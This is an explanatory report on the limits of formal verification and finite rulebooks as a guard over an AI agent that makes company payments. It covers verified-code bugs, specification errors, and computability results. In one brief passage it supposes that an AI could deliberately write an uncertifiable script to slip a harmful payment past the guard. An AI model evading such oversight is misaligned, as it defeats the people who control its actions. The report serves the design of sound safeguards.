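A later experiment also found bugs only outside the proved code. lean-zip is a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. They proved that compressing any data below a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation because the Claude agent testing the program might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers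 for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions, and found no memory errors in the proved code.

It did find two other bugs. One was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes for its own use when it reserves memory for *n* bytes of data. If *n* is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP file headers, which the agents had proved nothing about. When a header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

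The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program written in it, and the unproved header code had none either. The agents' main theorem also concerned recovering the original data, while the fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory errors. CompCert and the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied are therefore better evidence that proofs work.

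### Errors in the specifications and proofs

The proofs in those studies held up, but *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports a case in which some did not. It covers thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One made the code handle byte order differently on different processors, which stopped some Signal users from decrypting messages. In another, a counter wrapped round to zero, so the software reused numbers that must never repeat. The other four vulnerabilities were in the specifications and proofs.

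Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the five types of failure that Kobeissi identifies:

- Instructions specific to one kind of processor behave differently from the model that the proofs use.
- Code that calls the verified functions leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
- A specification is consistent but omits something that real use requires.
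- Code that assembles verified parts into a complete function puts them in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable.
- A specification or a proof contains an error, often because the software that builds the library accepts it without checking.

*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's own company, Symbolic Software, gives an example of the last type. To divide by a number and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor before dividing. One function in the specification divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. The specification's author reused 1,664 in the companion decompression function, which in one setting divides by 2 and should add 1. As a result, zero decompressed to 832 instead of zero under the specification.

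The program used the right formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the proof tool accept that module without checking it. Another module contained a false statement that numbers between 0 and 4,095 never exceed 1. It went undetected because the default settings skipped slow proofs, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the project's files that turned those proofs back on. Cryspen's documentation listed both modules as verified.

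Cryspen replied to Kobeissi's first findings before these errors became public. In that reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agreed that verified libraries can have bugs and that their users must also trust the compilers, the proof tools and any unverified code. His example was HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years his colleagues had twice found errors in its specifications, but users had more often found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that every change had to pass verification again before the team accepted it.

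Bhargavan's first claim still partly holds after Kobeissi's later findings. In two of the four cases where a specification was wrong, Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, compared it with the program, and both times the program was right. The second claim is hard to reconcile with settings that skipped the slow proofs. Symbolic Software sells security audits and was on bad terms with Cryspen, but anyone can check the settings and the faulty formula in the public code.

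Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states that only parts of the library are verified, reruns the proofs after every change, and records what it has proved for each kind of processor. Amazon has also been open about the proofs' limits. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that they cover fixed input sizes, which Amazon's researchers chose to exercise every branch and boundary condition in the code. The company's managers need a similar record for the guard, and their build system should treat a skipped proof as a failed one.

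### Translation into a proof language

The company's engineers might write the guard in Rust, a widely used programming language, and then have a tool translate it into a language designed for proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined hax, the tool that Cryspen uses to translate Rust into a proof language called F*. It does this in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that they preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi identified three kinds of gap:

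- The translation can change what the program means.
- The proof library treats some operations as given, without any description of what they do.
- Programmers can insert facts that nobody has proved.

He built five examples to demonstrate them. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three passed F*'s full checking. The other two failed it for an unrelated reason.

One example involved ChaCha20, an encryption method that repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library specified only that a rotation takes a 32-bit number and returns another. Kobeissi's code used the correct amounts, but F* would also have accepted 15, 11, 7 and 6, which would make the encryption weak. In another example, the programmer told F* to assume that a certain bit was 0 immediately after the code had set it to 1. F* could then use this contradiction to prove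 anything about the rest of the function.

A third example involves arithmetic like the guard's. When a sum gets too large, Rust stops the program in test builds but by default lets the number wrap round in release builds, and hax models only the first behaviour. Suppose the engineers had kept the flawed check `total + amount <= LIMIT` and satisfied the prover by adding a precondition that amounts are small. If a huge amount arrived anyway, the guard would stop in the translated model, but in the released version the sum would become negative and the payment would go through.

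Symbolic Software grants that hax provides real verification for simple arithmetic with clear bounds and for loops that run a fixed number of times. Most of the company's rules would need little more than that. The engineers could also avoid the translation by writing the guard in Lean, as Sankar and colleagues did. The guard would then depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, so bugs like the one in the lean-zip experiment could affect it.

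### Whether the trusted base grows with the rules

The proof checker, compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware make up most of the trusted base, and they are the same for 45 rules as for 10,000. The unproved connecting code can also be small next to the proved part. In HACL* it comes to less than 1% of the verified code, and in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the layers where they found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines. This is the best argument for a very large body of verified safety code, since the company can add thousands of proved rules without having to trust much more.

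The 10,000 rules are not independent protections, because they share the same base, and a runtime bug that corrupts the guard's memory could disable them all at once. A guard of 130,000 lines is also more likely than one of 583 lines to hit a bug in the same compiler and runtime, because it uses them in more varied ways. Csmith found the most compiler bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, a size that Yang and colleagues found surprisingly large.

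Other parts of the base do grow, because every new kind of fact that the rules use, such as a supplier's country or the date of a contract, needs code to look it up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lookup independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious unnoticed mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 5% with 50 lookups and about 86% with 2,000.

Large projects also tend to accumulate special assumptions. Runtime Verification, a verification company, explains in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* that its engineers write a substitute model of any piece of code its tools can't handle. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. It found that, besides the usual assumptions about Lean and the translation, the proofs assumed that memory was consistent and that certain lookup tables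 were correct.

The company can limit this growth by making its rules share a small set of facts. A thousand rules about the amount of a payment need only one lookup, while a rule about the supplier's country needs a new one. Testers can then concentrate on the connecting code, because the proofs cover the rest of the guard. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the unproved parts and the verification tools, and these tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs the team had found. The specification is harder to keep small, because it gets longer with every rule.

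## Whether the specification says what its authors meant

The argument's second premise is that each rule in the specification says what its authors meant. Proofs about the guard assume this, so the company has to check it in other ways.

### Wrong, weak and vacuous rules

A *wrong rule* requires something different from what its authors wanted. Suppose the company's records give amounts in dollars, but an engineer writes the limit in cents:

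```
Wanted:   a manager confirms every payment above $500
Written:  allowed(p) ⇒ amount(p) ≤ 50000 or confirmed(p)
```

The agent can now pay up to $50,000 without asking anyone.

A *weak rule* blocks some ways of causing a harm and leaves others open:

```
Wanted:   the agent never pays for the same delivery twice
Written:  no two allowed payments have the same invoice number
```

The company would want to keep the written rule, but if a supplier follows up invoice 1047 with a reminder numbered 1047-R, the rule would still allow the agent to pay both.

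A *vacuous rule* is satisfied whatever the guard does, because it never applies to anything:

```
Wanted:   payments to new suppliers wait 24 hours
Written:  allowed(p) and status(p) = "new" ⇒ waited(p) ≥ 24
```

If the company's database labels new suppliers "pending", no payment has the status "new". In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a prover given the possible labels will accept this rule. The guard will then pay new suppliers without any delay.

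In all three examples, somebody foresaw the harm and tried to write a rule against it. Harms that nobody foresaw are a separate problem. Staff will probably notice a wrong rule fairly soon if it blocks ordinary payments, but they could work with a weak or vacuous one for years, because nothing unusual happens until the harm occurs.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, partly because of a rule about when the aircraft could brake. Two of the 70 people on board died.

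An A320 has three ways to slow down after landing. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise and press the aircraft onto its wheels, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in flight, so software kept them off until the aircraft was on the ground. It judged this from sensors:

- The spoilers could open if both main landing gears carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
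- The reversers could work only if both main landing gears carried that weight.

The crew had been warned of sudden wind changes, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then, neither of the two conditions was true, so the spoilers and reversers stayed off, and the pilots could not override the software. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more to engage. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment.

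The program contained no errors and did what its specification required, according to *12.2 Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*. But the specification left out a landing in which the wheels on only one side touch the ground for several seconds. Its authors meant "on the ground" but wrote "on the ground on both sides", which is the same thing in almost every landing.

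This mistake blocked a needed action, whereas people tend to worry about safeguards that allow too much. The company's guard could also block a needed action, such as an insurance premium payment on the day the cover runs out.

The official cause of the Warsaw accident was the crew's decisions, since they landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots when they could have climbed away and tried again. The braking logic was a contributing factor. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin suggested early on that the requirements may have been specified wrongly. He also rewrote the crew manual's description of the braking system as diagrams with exact conditions, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in it. Writing a rule precisely can therefore improve it even if nobody proves anything about it.

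### The proofs about WPA2

In 2017, the WPA2 standard protected nearly all secure Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins such a network, it and the router agree on a fresh secret key by exchanging four messages, known as the 4-way handshake. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, describes a 2005 paper in which He, Sundararajan and three colleagues proved that this handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages or replays them. Other researchers had proved that the encryption itself is secure, provided that nonces never repeat under the same key. A *nonce* is a number that the phone combines with the key to encrypt one packet of data.

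Both results were correct, and attackers could still read people's traffic, as Vanhoef showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* in 2017. The attack works like this:

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The phone replies with the fourth, installs the key, and starts counting its nonces from the beginning.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The router concludes that its own message got lost and sends it again.
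3. The phone accepts the repeated message, installs the same key a second time, and resets its count. It now encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

Each combination of key and nonce gives one stream of random-looking bits, *k*. The phone encrypts a packet *m* by combining the two bit by bit, an operation written ⊕, in which combining anything with itself cancels it out. If the phone encrypts two packets with the same *k*, an attacker who has recorded both can compute

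(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The result no longer contains the key. If the attacker can guess the first packet, which is often easy because many packets have standard contents, they can immediately work out the second.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates anyone, so the attack does not contradict the 2005 proof. Vanhoef explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption proof assumed that a device never uses the same key with the same nonce twice, but the handshake proof did not establish this. The proved property was too weak because it ruled out reading private traffic by stealing the key, but not by exploiting nonce reuse.

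Windows and iOS broke the standard by refusing a repeated third message, which protected them from the main attack, though not from a related one. Devices that followed the specification more closely were less safe. Vanhoef found the problem while rereading familiar code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs a key ran twice.

Other researchers later spent about 12 person-months on a much fuller model of WPA2 that included nonce reuse. The model exhibited the attacks when they left out the fixes that manufacturers had since adopted, and they proved that the keys from the handshake were secure once they added those fixes. Formal methods could handle the problem well enough once somebody knew to include it in the model.

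### Errors in two spacecraft

These two famous cases don't show how common such errors are. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined every safety-related software error found during the integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Each error had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely.

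In about half the cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main human cause was that people had failed to recognise or understand what was required. A proof may not catch this kind of error, because it compares a program with its requirements as written. If an engineer misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the formal specification and the program, the program will match the specification and the proof will succeed.

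Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a missing requirement. Functional faults that affected safety were more than twice as likely as other functional faults to result from imprecise or unsystematic specifications. Wrong values in conditions and limits, like the $50,000 in the payment rule, were especially dangerous, and 73% of these faults were safety-related. The libcrux specification contained the same kind of error, because someone had reused a rounding constant from another formula.

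The study covers only errors found before launch, so it leaves out any that testers missed, and the software is decades old. It is still good evidence that careful engineers misread requirements often enough to matter. Lutz and Mikulski also report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that teams working on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

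### What it is worth to know the rule

The December 2026 experiment compared informal proofs with three other methods by having Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known *logic bugs*, with and without the intended rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. A guard that paid reminder 1047-R would have such a bug. Logic bugs seldom cause crashes, so standard testing tools have nothing to detect.

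The bugs came from four open-source projects, including nine from the database SQLite and eight from an image library. The model had to submit an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions of the code behaved differently, and it had three attempts per bug with up to 1,000 inputs in each. Help Net Security gives these results:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
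|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (analysing the program with symbols in place of actual inputs) | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

When the model attempted proofs, it missed 13 of the 21 bugs only because it lacked the right property to prove. This suggests that writing down a property such as "the agent never pays for the same delivery twice" is a large part of finding the flaw, and that a model can often do the rest.

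The result probably overstates how much a company's own rules would help it. The researchers gave the model the one rule they knew the code had broken, which told it roughly where to look for the violation. A company with 10,000 rules does not know which ones its software breaks. The experiment also assumed that the supplied rules were correct, so it could not test whether a model can recognise a bad rule.

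The models may also have found some of the bugs because they remembered them. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. But nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model, and the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, still found five of those nine by reviewing the code without the rule.

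Models are also getting better at working out the rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Outside the benchmark, attempts at informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier. The verifier's job resembles the guard's because it decides whether other programs are safe to run inside the core of the operating system.

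The company should expect less help of this kind. The purpose of a database or an image library is fairly clear from its code and documentation, and millions of people rely on the answers being right. But perhaps two managers know whether a certain supplier may send invoices in instalments, and they may disagree.

### Why 10,000 rules are hard to review

Reviewing each rule separately for five minutes would catch many wrong rules but fewer weak ones, because some rules are harmful only in combination. Suppose one rule allows payments of up to $500 without a manager's confirmation, and another allows the agent to pay certain suppliers in instalments. Both would pass a five-minute review. Together they let the agent pay a $4,000 invoice in eight instalments of $500, none of which needs a manager's confirmation.

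The number of possible pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000.

Reviewing every pair at five minutes each would take more than 2,000 years of full-time work. Most pairs are unrelated, and software can pick out the pairs whose rules apply to the same payments, but that might still leave hundreds of thousands to review. Some problems also arise only when three or more rules interact.

Even if the reviewers overlook a mistake in only one rule in every thousand, a specification of ten thousand will still contain ten mistaken rules. The company will not know which ones, and an agent that tries many actions may well find some of them by accident.

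### One short property above the rules

The company can avoid part of this problem by proving something short about all the rules together. For every supplier *s*, at any time, it might require

paid(*s*) ≤ delivered(*s*),

where paid(*s*) is everything the agent has paid that supplier and delivered(*s*) is the agreed price of everything the warehouse has received from it. A manager can review this one line and the definitions of its two terms in an afternoon. If the engineers try to prove that the guard always maintains it, any combination of rules that allows an overpayment will stop the proof. The engineers would discover the flaw with reminder 1047-R in this way, without anyone having to think of reminders.

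Category Labs took this approach with its proof about transaction fees on a blockchain, which it began from a design document. The work exposed a flaw before anyone had written the code: the design checked only the sender's balance. In May 2026, a violation of a property similar to the one Category Labs was proving halted another blockchain, Sui.

A property like this would also have helped with WPA2. Anyone trying to prove "an attacker cannot read the messages", instead of "an attacker cannot learn the key", would have had to show that nonces never repeat, and would have failed because WPA2 allowed them to repeat.

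It would have helped less with flight 2904. "The spoilers open within two seconds of landing" is short and clear, but somebody still has to define landing, and the obvious definition is the one that failed. The payment property has the same weakness in its definition of delivered(*s*). If a warehouse worker records the same pallet twice, the agent can pay for it twice without violating the property. A few short properties cannot replace all the rules, because many rules, such as those about customers' bank details, have nothing to do with the sums paid to suppliers.

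### Trying the rules out

Some specifications are *executable*, which means that a computer can run them on an example and show what they require. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues did something close to this for an aircraft. They wrote a mathematical model of the logic a flight guidance system uses to switch modes, in place of a list of English sentences saying what the system "shall" do, and tested how far they could analyze the model formally.

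The company could run its rules on every payment it made last year and list the cases where the rules and its staff decided differently. Managers who cannot read code can still judge whether the company should have paid a particular bill. This test would expose the $50,000 limit as soon as it reached a large payment that staff had sent to a manager. It would miss situations that did not arise last year, and landings on one wheel were presumably rare in the A320's records too.

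A checklist can suggest some of the missing examples. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* whether the specification covers values outside the normal range for every input and says what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. For the guard, this means asking about a payment of −$1,000 or a supplier database that does not respond.

Vacuous rules are the easiest to find because software can look for them without knowing what anyone intended. A *solver* is a program that either finds values that meet a set of conditions or proves that none exist. For each rule, the engineers can ask it two questions:

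- Is there any possible payment to which this rule applies?
- Is there any payment that the guard would treat differently if this rule were deleted?

For the rule about new suppliers, the answer to both questions is no. The whole check could run overnight for 10,000 rules. A "no" to the second question does not always mean a mistake, because rules that merely repeat others also get that answer. The check also depends on an accurate list of possible values. If the engineers list "new" as a valid label when it isn't, the solver will construct a payment with that label and find no problem.

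### Writing the rules twice

Two teams could independently turn the company's English policy into code. A solver could then search for any payment on which the two versions disagree. If one team allows refunds below $500 and the other allows refunds up to and including $500, the solver will find that they disagree on a refund of exactly $500, and a manager can say which team is right. The question is worth the manager's time because it is concrete and the answer has already been shown to matter.

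The method fails where both teams make the same mistake. When researchers had several programs written from one specification, two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each team gets 1% of the 10,000 rules wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both get about one rule wrong. If a fifth of their mistakes have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the policy, they will both get at least 20 wrong. Two AI models with similar training might share even more mistakes than two human teams. The method also cannot detect a bad policy, because two faithful versions of it will agree.

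### Rules drafted by AI

The company will want an AI to write the first draft of its 10,000 rules, but *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In March 2026, its author and a client tried to get Claude to write a more demanding property than the usual obvious invariant, such as a *liveness* property, which states that something good eventually happens, as in "the guard eventually pays every valid invoice". Claude could not do it, even with explicit instructions. The author added that this might be laughably out of date by June.

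A specification may well say what its authors meant, and results on small programs are already good. In Clever, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. It also found errors in the benchmark's reference specifications, which were supposed to be the correct answers.

An AI can also infer rules from existing software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, works out what properties the functions should have, and tests whether they have them. The company could have an AI read its old accounting program and policy manual in the same way. A mistake in the old program could then become a rule in the new specification.

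People still have to review the drafts, and they can easily approve a well-written rule that is slightly wrong. The Signal project had experts review every specification, but those experts were looking for security properties that cryptographers have discussed for decades. The company's managers have no similar history of discussion to rely on. Rather than read thousands of lines of logic, they would do better to ask the AI for examples, particularly payments on which two reasonable readings of the policy give different answers.

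Weak rules are the hardest of the three to find, because what they require is correct but incomplete. The best check is probably for the company to give the rules to a person or a second AI and ask for a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a loss. The logic-bug experiment suggests that the company should name the loss. "Find a way to make us pay twice for one delivery" is likely to get better results than "find a problem with these rules".

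## Whether a finite set of rules can settle every case

Suppose all 10,000 of the company's rules are correct. The argument's third premise is that together they rule out every serious way of failing. They can do that only if the guard can tell when something breaks a rule. This is easy for a single payment, because the guard only has to look up the amount and the confirmation. It is harder when the agent proposes a program. An agent with hundreds of invoices may well write a script to pay them, and before the script runs, the company would like to know whether it will ever send an unconfirmed payment above $500. Results from the theory of computation show that no checker can answer that question correctly for every program. Some recent papers conclude from such results that nobody can fully verify an advanced AI.

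### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. Determining this is called the *halting problem*. Running the program doesn't always settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

To see why, suppose somebody had written a program D that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use D to write another program, G, which works like this:

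1. G receives the code of some program.
2. It uses D to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
3. If D's answer is "it stops", G loops forever. If D's answer is "it runs forever", G stops.

When G is given its own code, it loops forever if D's answer is that G stops, and it stops if D's answer is that G runs forever. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

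The same limit applies to the payment rule. Take any program M and any input w, and write this script:

```
run M on w, sending nothing
if M stops:
    send an unconfirmed payment of $70,000
```

The script breaks the rule exactly when M stops. If the company had a checker that was right about every script, anyone could find out whether M stops by wrapping M in these lines and submitting the script. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so the company cannot have such a checker. Pérez-Acle, whose theorem about rulebooks is the most thorough recent treatment, takes this construction from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence.

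The same argument applies to behaviour other than payments. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which replaces the last line of the script with any behaviour that determines whether the program has the property. He also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "This script contains no instruction that sends a payment". A computer can check that property quickly, and every script that has it obeys the payment rule.

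### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that may read a program's code and run it for as long as it likes. Its rulebook is finite, and every verdict needs a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. To certify that a script breaks the payment rule, for example, it is enough to give the number of steps after which the forbidden payment occurs. He then works out which verdicts can always have a certificate. In the company's terms, his results for three kinds of requirement are:

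| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send an unconfirmed payment above $500 | Yes | No |
| Never let outgoing email depend on a customer's bank details | No | No |
| Eventually answer every supplier's query | No | No |

For the email rule, he compares two runs of a program that differ only in the secret. The program complies if both runs send the same messages in the same order, regardless of timing. If the third message differs between the runs, that proves a leak. But a program can also leak by sending a third message in one run and never sending it in the other. However long an observer waits, they can't tell whether the second run will never send the message or is just slow.

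The rule about queries fails for a similar reason. A program could respond to query number *n* by running M for *n* steps and answering unless M has stopped by then. It answers every query if and only if M never stops, so a certificate of compliance would also certify that M never stops. Violations are no easier to confirm, because an unanswered query may still be answered later.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every case of compliance only if a finite record of visible behaviour settles each case permanently. He advises people who write rules to require something that the program visibly does. "The script obtains a manager's signature before its first payment" meets this condition, because nothing can undo the signature once it appears in the log. If the rule instead said "before every payment", no log could confirm compliance, because a later payment could still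 break the rule. The advice is therefore of limited use to the company, since most of its rules are prohibitions.

### Why more rules do not close the gap

A rulebook is *sound* if it never approves a program that breaks the requirement. For any sound rulebook, somebody can write a program that does the following:

1. Search for a certificate with which the rulebook would approve this very program.
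2. If the search finds one, send the forbidden payment.

If such a certificate existed, a program that breaks the rule would be certified as safe. That cannot happen under a sound rulebook, so no certificate exists. The search therefore goes on forever and the program never pays anyone, which means it is safe even though the rulebook provides no way to certify it.

The program needs to contain only the rulebook's checking code and a short fixed wrapper, so a sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to approve a safe program of about *n* bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added about 940 characters each time. The company could add a rule approving the missed program, but the same method would then produce another safe program that the larger rulebook doesn't approve. This would still be true if the company expanded the rulebook from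 10,000 rules to 10 billion.

But this error is on the cautious side, because the rulebook excludes a safe program rather than allowing a dangerous one. The excluded program also does nothing useful, so the company loses nothing without it. The proof does not imply that the rulebook must also exclude programs the company wants.

### A short script that nobody can certify

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but it is still unproved, and *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (2026) treated it as an open problem in October. Pérez-Acle's example of a program whose safety depends on it would look like this in the company's terms:

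```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        send an unconfirmed payment of $70,000
```

A programmer can understand these three lines immediately, but nobody knows whether they are safe. The script obeys the rule if and only if the conjecture is true, so a certificate for the script would settle the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran his version for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and saw no violation. He ran the same test on a script built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, and caught the violation at step 1,001. The test can therefore catch violations, but only those that occur before it stops.

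A script of this kind can become certifiable without changing. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes Turing machines that encode famous problems. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of instructions with one entry for each "state". One machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one with 744 states halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. Until November 2026 nobody could certify that the 744-state machine runs forever. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that several independent programs checked the proof. A gatekeeper could now accept that proof as a certificate, together with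 a proof that the machine halts only if the hypothesis is false.

Settling some cases requires stronger assumptions as well as better mathematicians. For example, a Turing machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel the axioms cannot prove that it never halts. A gatekeeper that accepted only proofs from those axioms could therefore never approve a script that is safe only if this machine never halts.

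### Time limits

Companies rarely let a script run forever. If a script is limited to *T* steps, a computer can answer every question in the table by running the script for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where payments have no effect, and checking what happens. For the query rule, it does this for some fixed number of queries.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that reads the code cannot always be right unless it spends roughly as long on some scripts as it would take to run them to the limit. His proof uses a script that runs the checker on the script's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before the limit, the script has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, he tested eight checkers on scripts of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each script to the limit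 was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

For a script with a one-hour limit, this takes an hour of computing, which is practical for the company. Relying on the finite memory of real computers is much less practical. A script with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states, so if it runs for 2^*m* steps without misbehaving, it has started to repeat itself and will never misbehave. With only 100 bits, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

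A sandbox run also uses particular data, and next month's invoices will be different. For prohibitions, the company can more simply leave the guard in place to check each payment when the script tries to send it, so the guard doesn't have to predict anything. The query rule becomes enforceable if the company replaces "eventually" with "within 30 days", because anyone can see on day 31 whether an answer has gone out. The email rule is harder to enforce, because a guard that monitors one run cannot check what the email would have been if the bank details had been different.

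### How rare the hard cases are

Pérez-Acle also estimated how often ordinary programs perform a forbidden operation. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that only 1.6% ever did. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

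He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". That is probably right, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they look, because he left out the programs whose true status he could not establish, and the hardest cases are the most likely to be among them. The confidentiality test also still made a small share of errors however long it ran. From 64 steps on, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Every wrongly rejected program he examined published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

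The work on Turing machines is better evidence, because it left no cases out. Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines that they needed to consider halts when it starts on a blank tape. They knew that no single method could work for machines of every size, so they wrote many methods, each suited to a family of machines. These methods settled all but 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of those proofs took almost 7,000 lines of Rocq. Another of the 13 machines behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

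The problem is still unsolved for six states. The bbchallenge wiki listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. Deciding at least one of them, known as Antihydra, looks like a hard mathematical problem in its own right.

Hard cases are therefore very rare among small programs, but they appear in programs with only six states. A payment script is unlikely to contain one by accident. An AI could deliberately write one to get a harmful script past the guard, but a guard that refuses whatever it cannot certify would still block it. Their rarity matters mainly for the company's convenience, because it suggests that such a guard need not reject many harmless scripts.

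### Two broader claims about AI

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit that applies even to single actions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan writes each interaction with an AI as one string *x*, containing the input, the output and the policy. He assumes that a substantial share of all possible strings comply with the policy, so some compliant ones must be very complex. He then proves that for any sound system of proof, once *n* is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

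*x* complies with the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a statement of this form, and then print the *x* in it. That program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly log *n* more to specify *n*. For large *n* this is far less than *n*, so the complexity of *x* would be less than *n*, which contradicts the statement.

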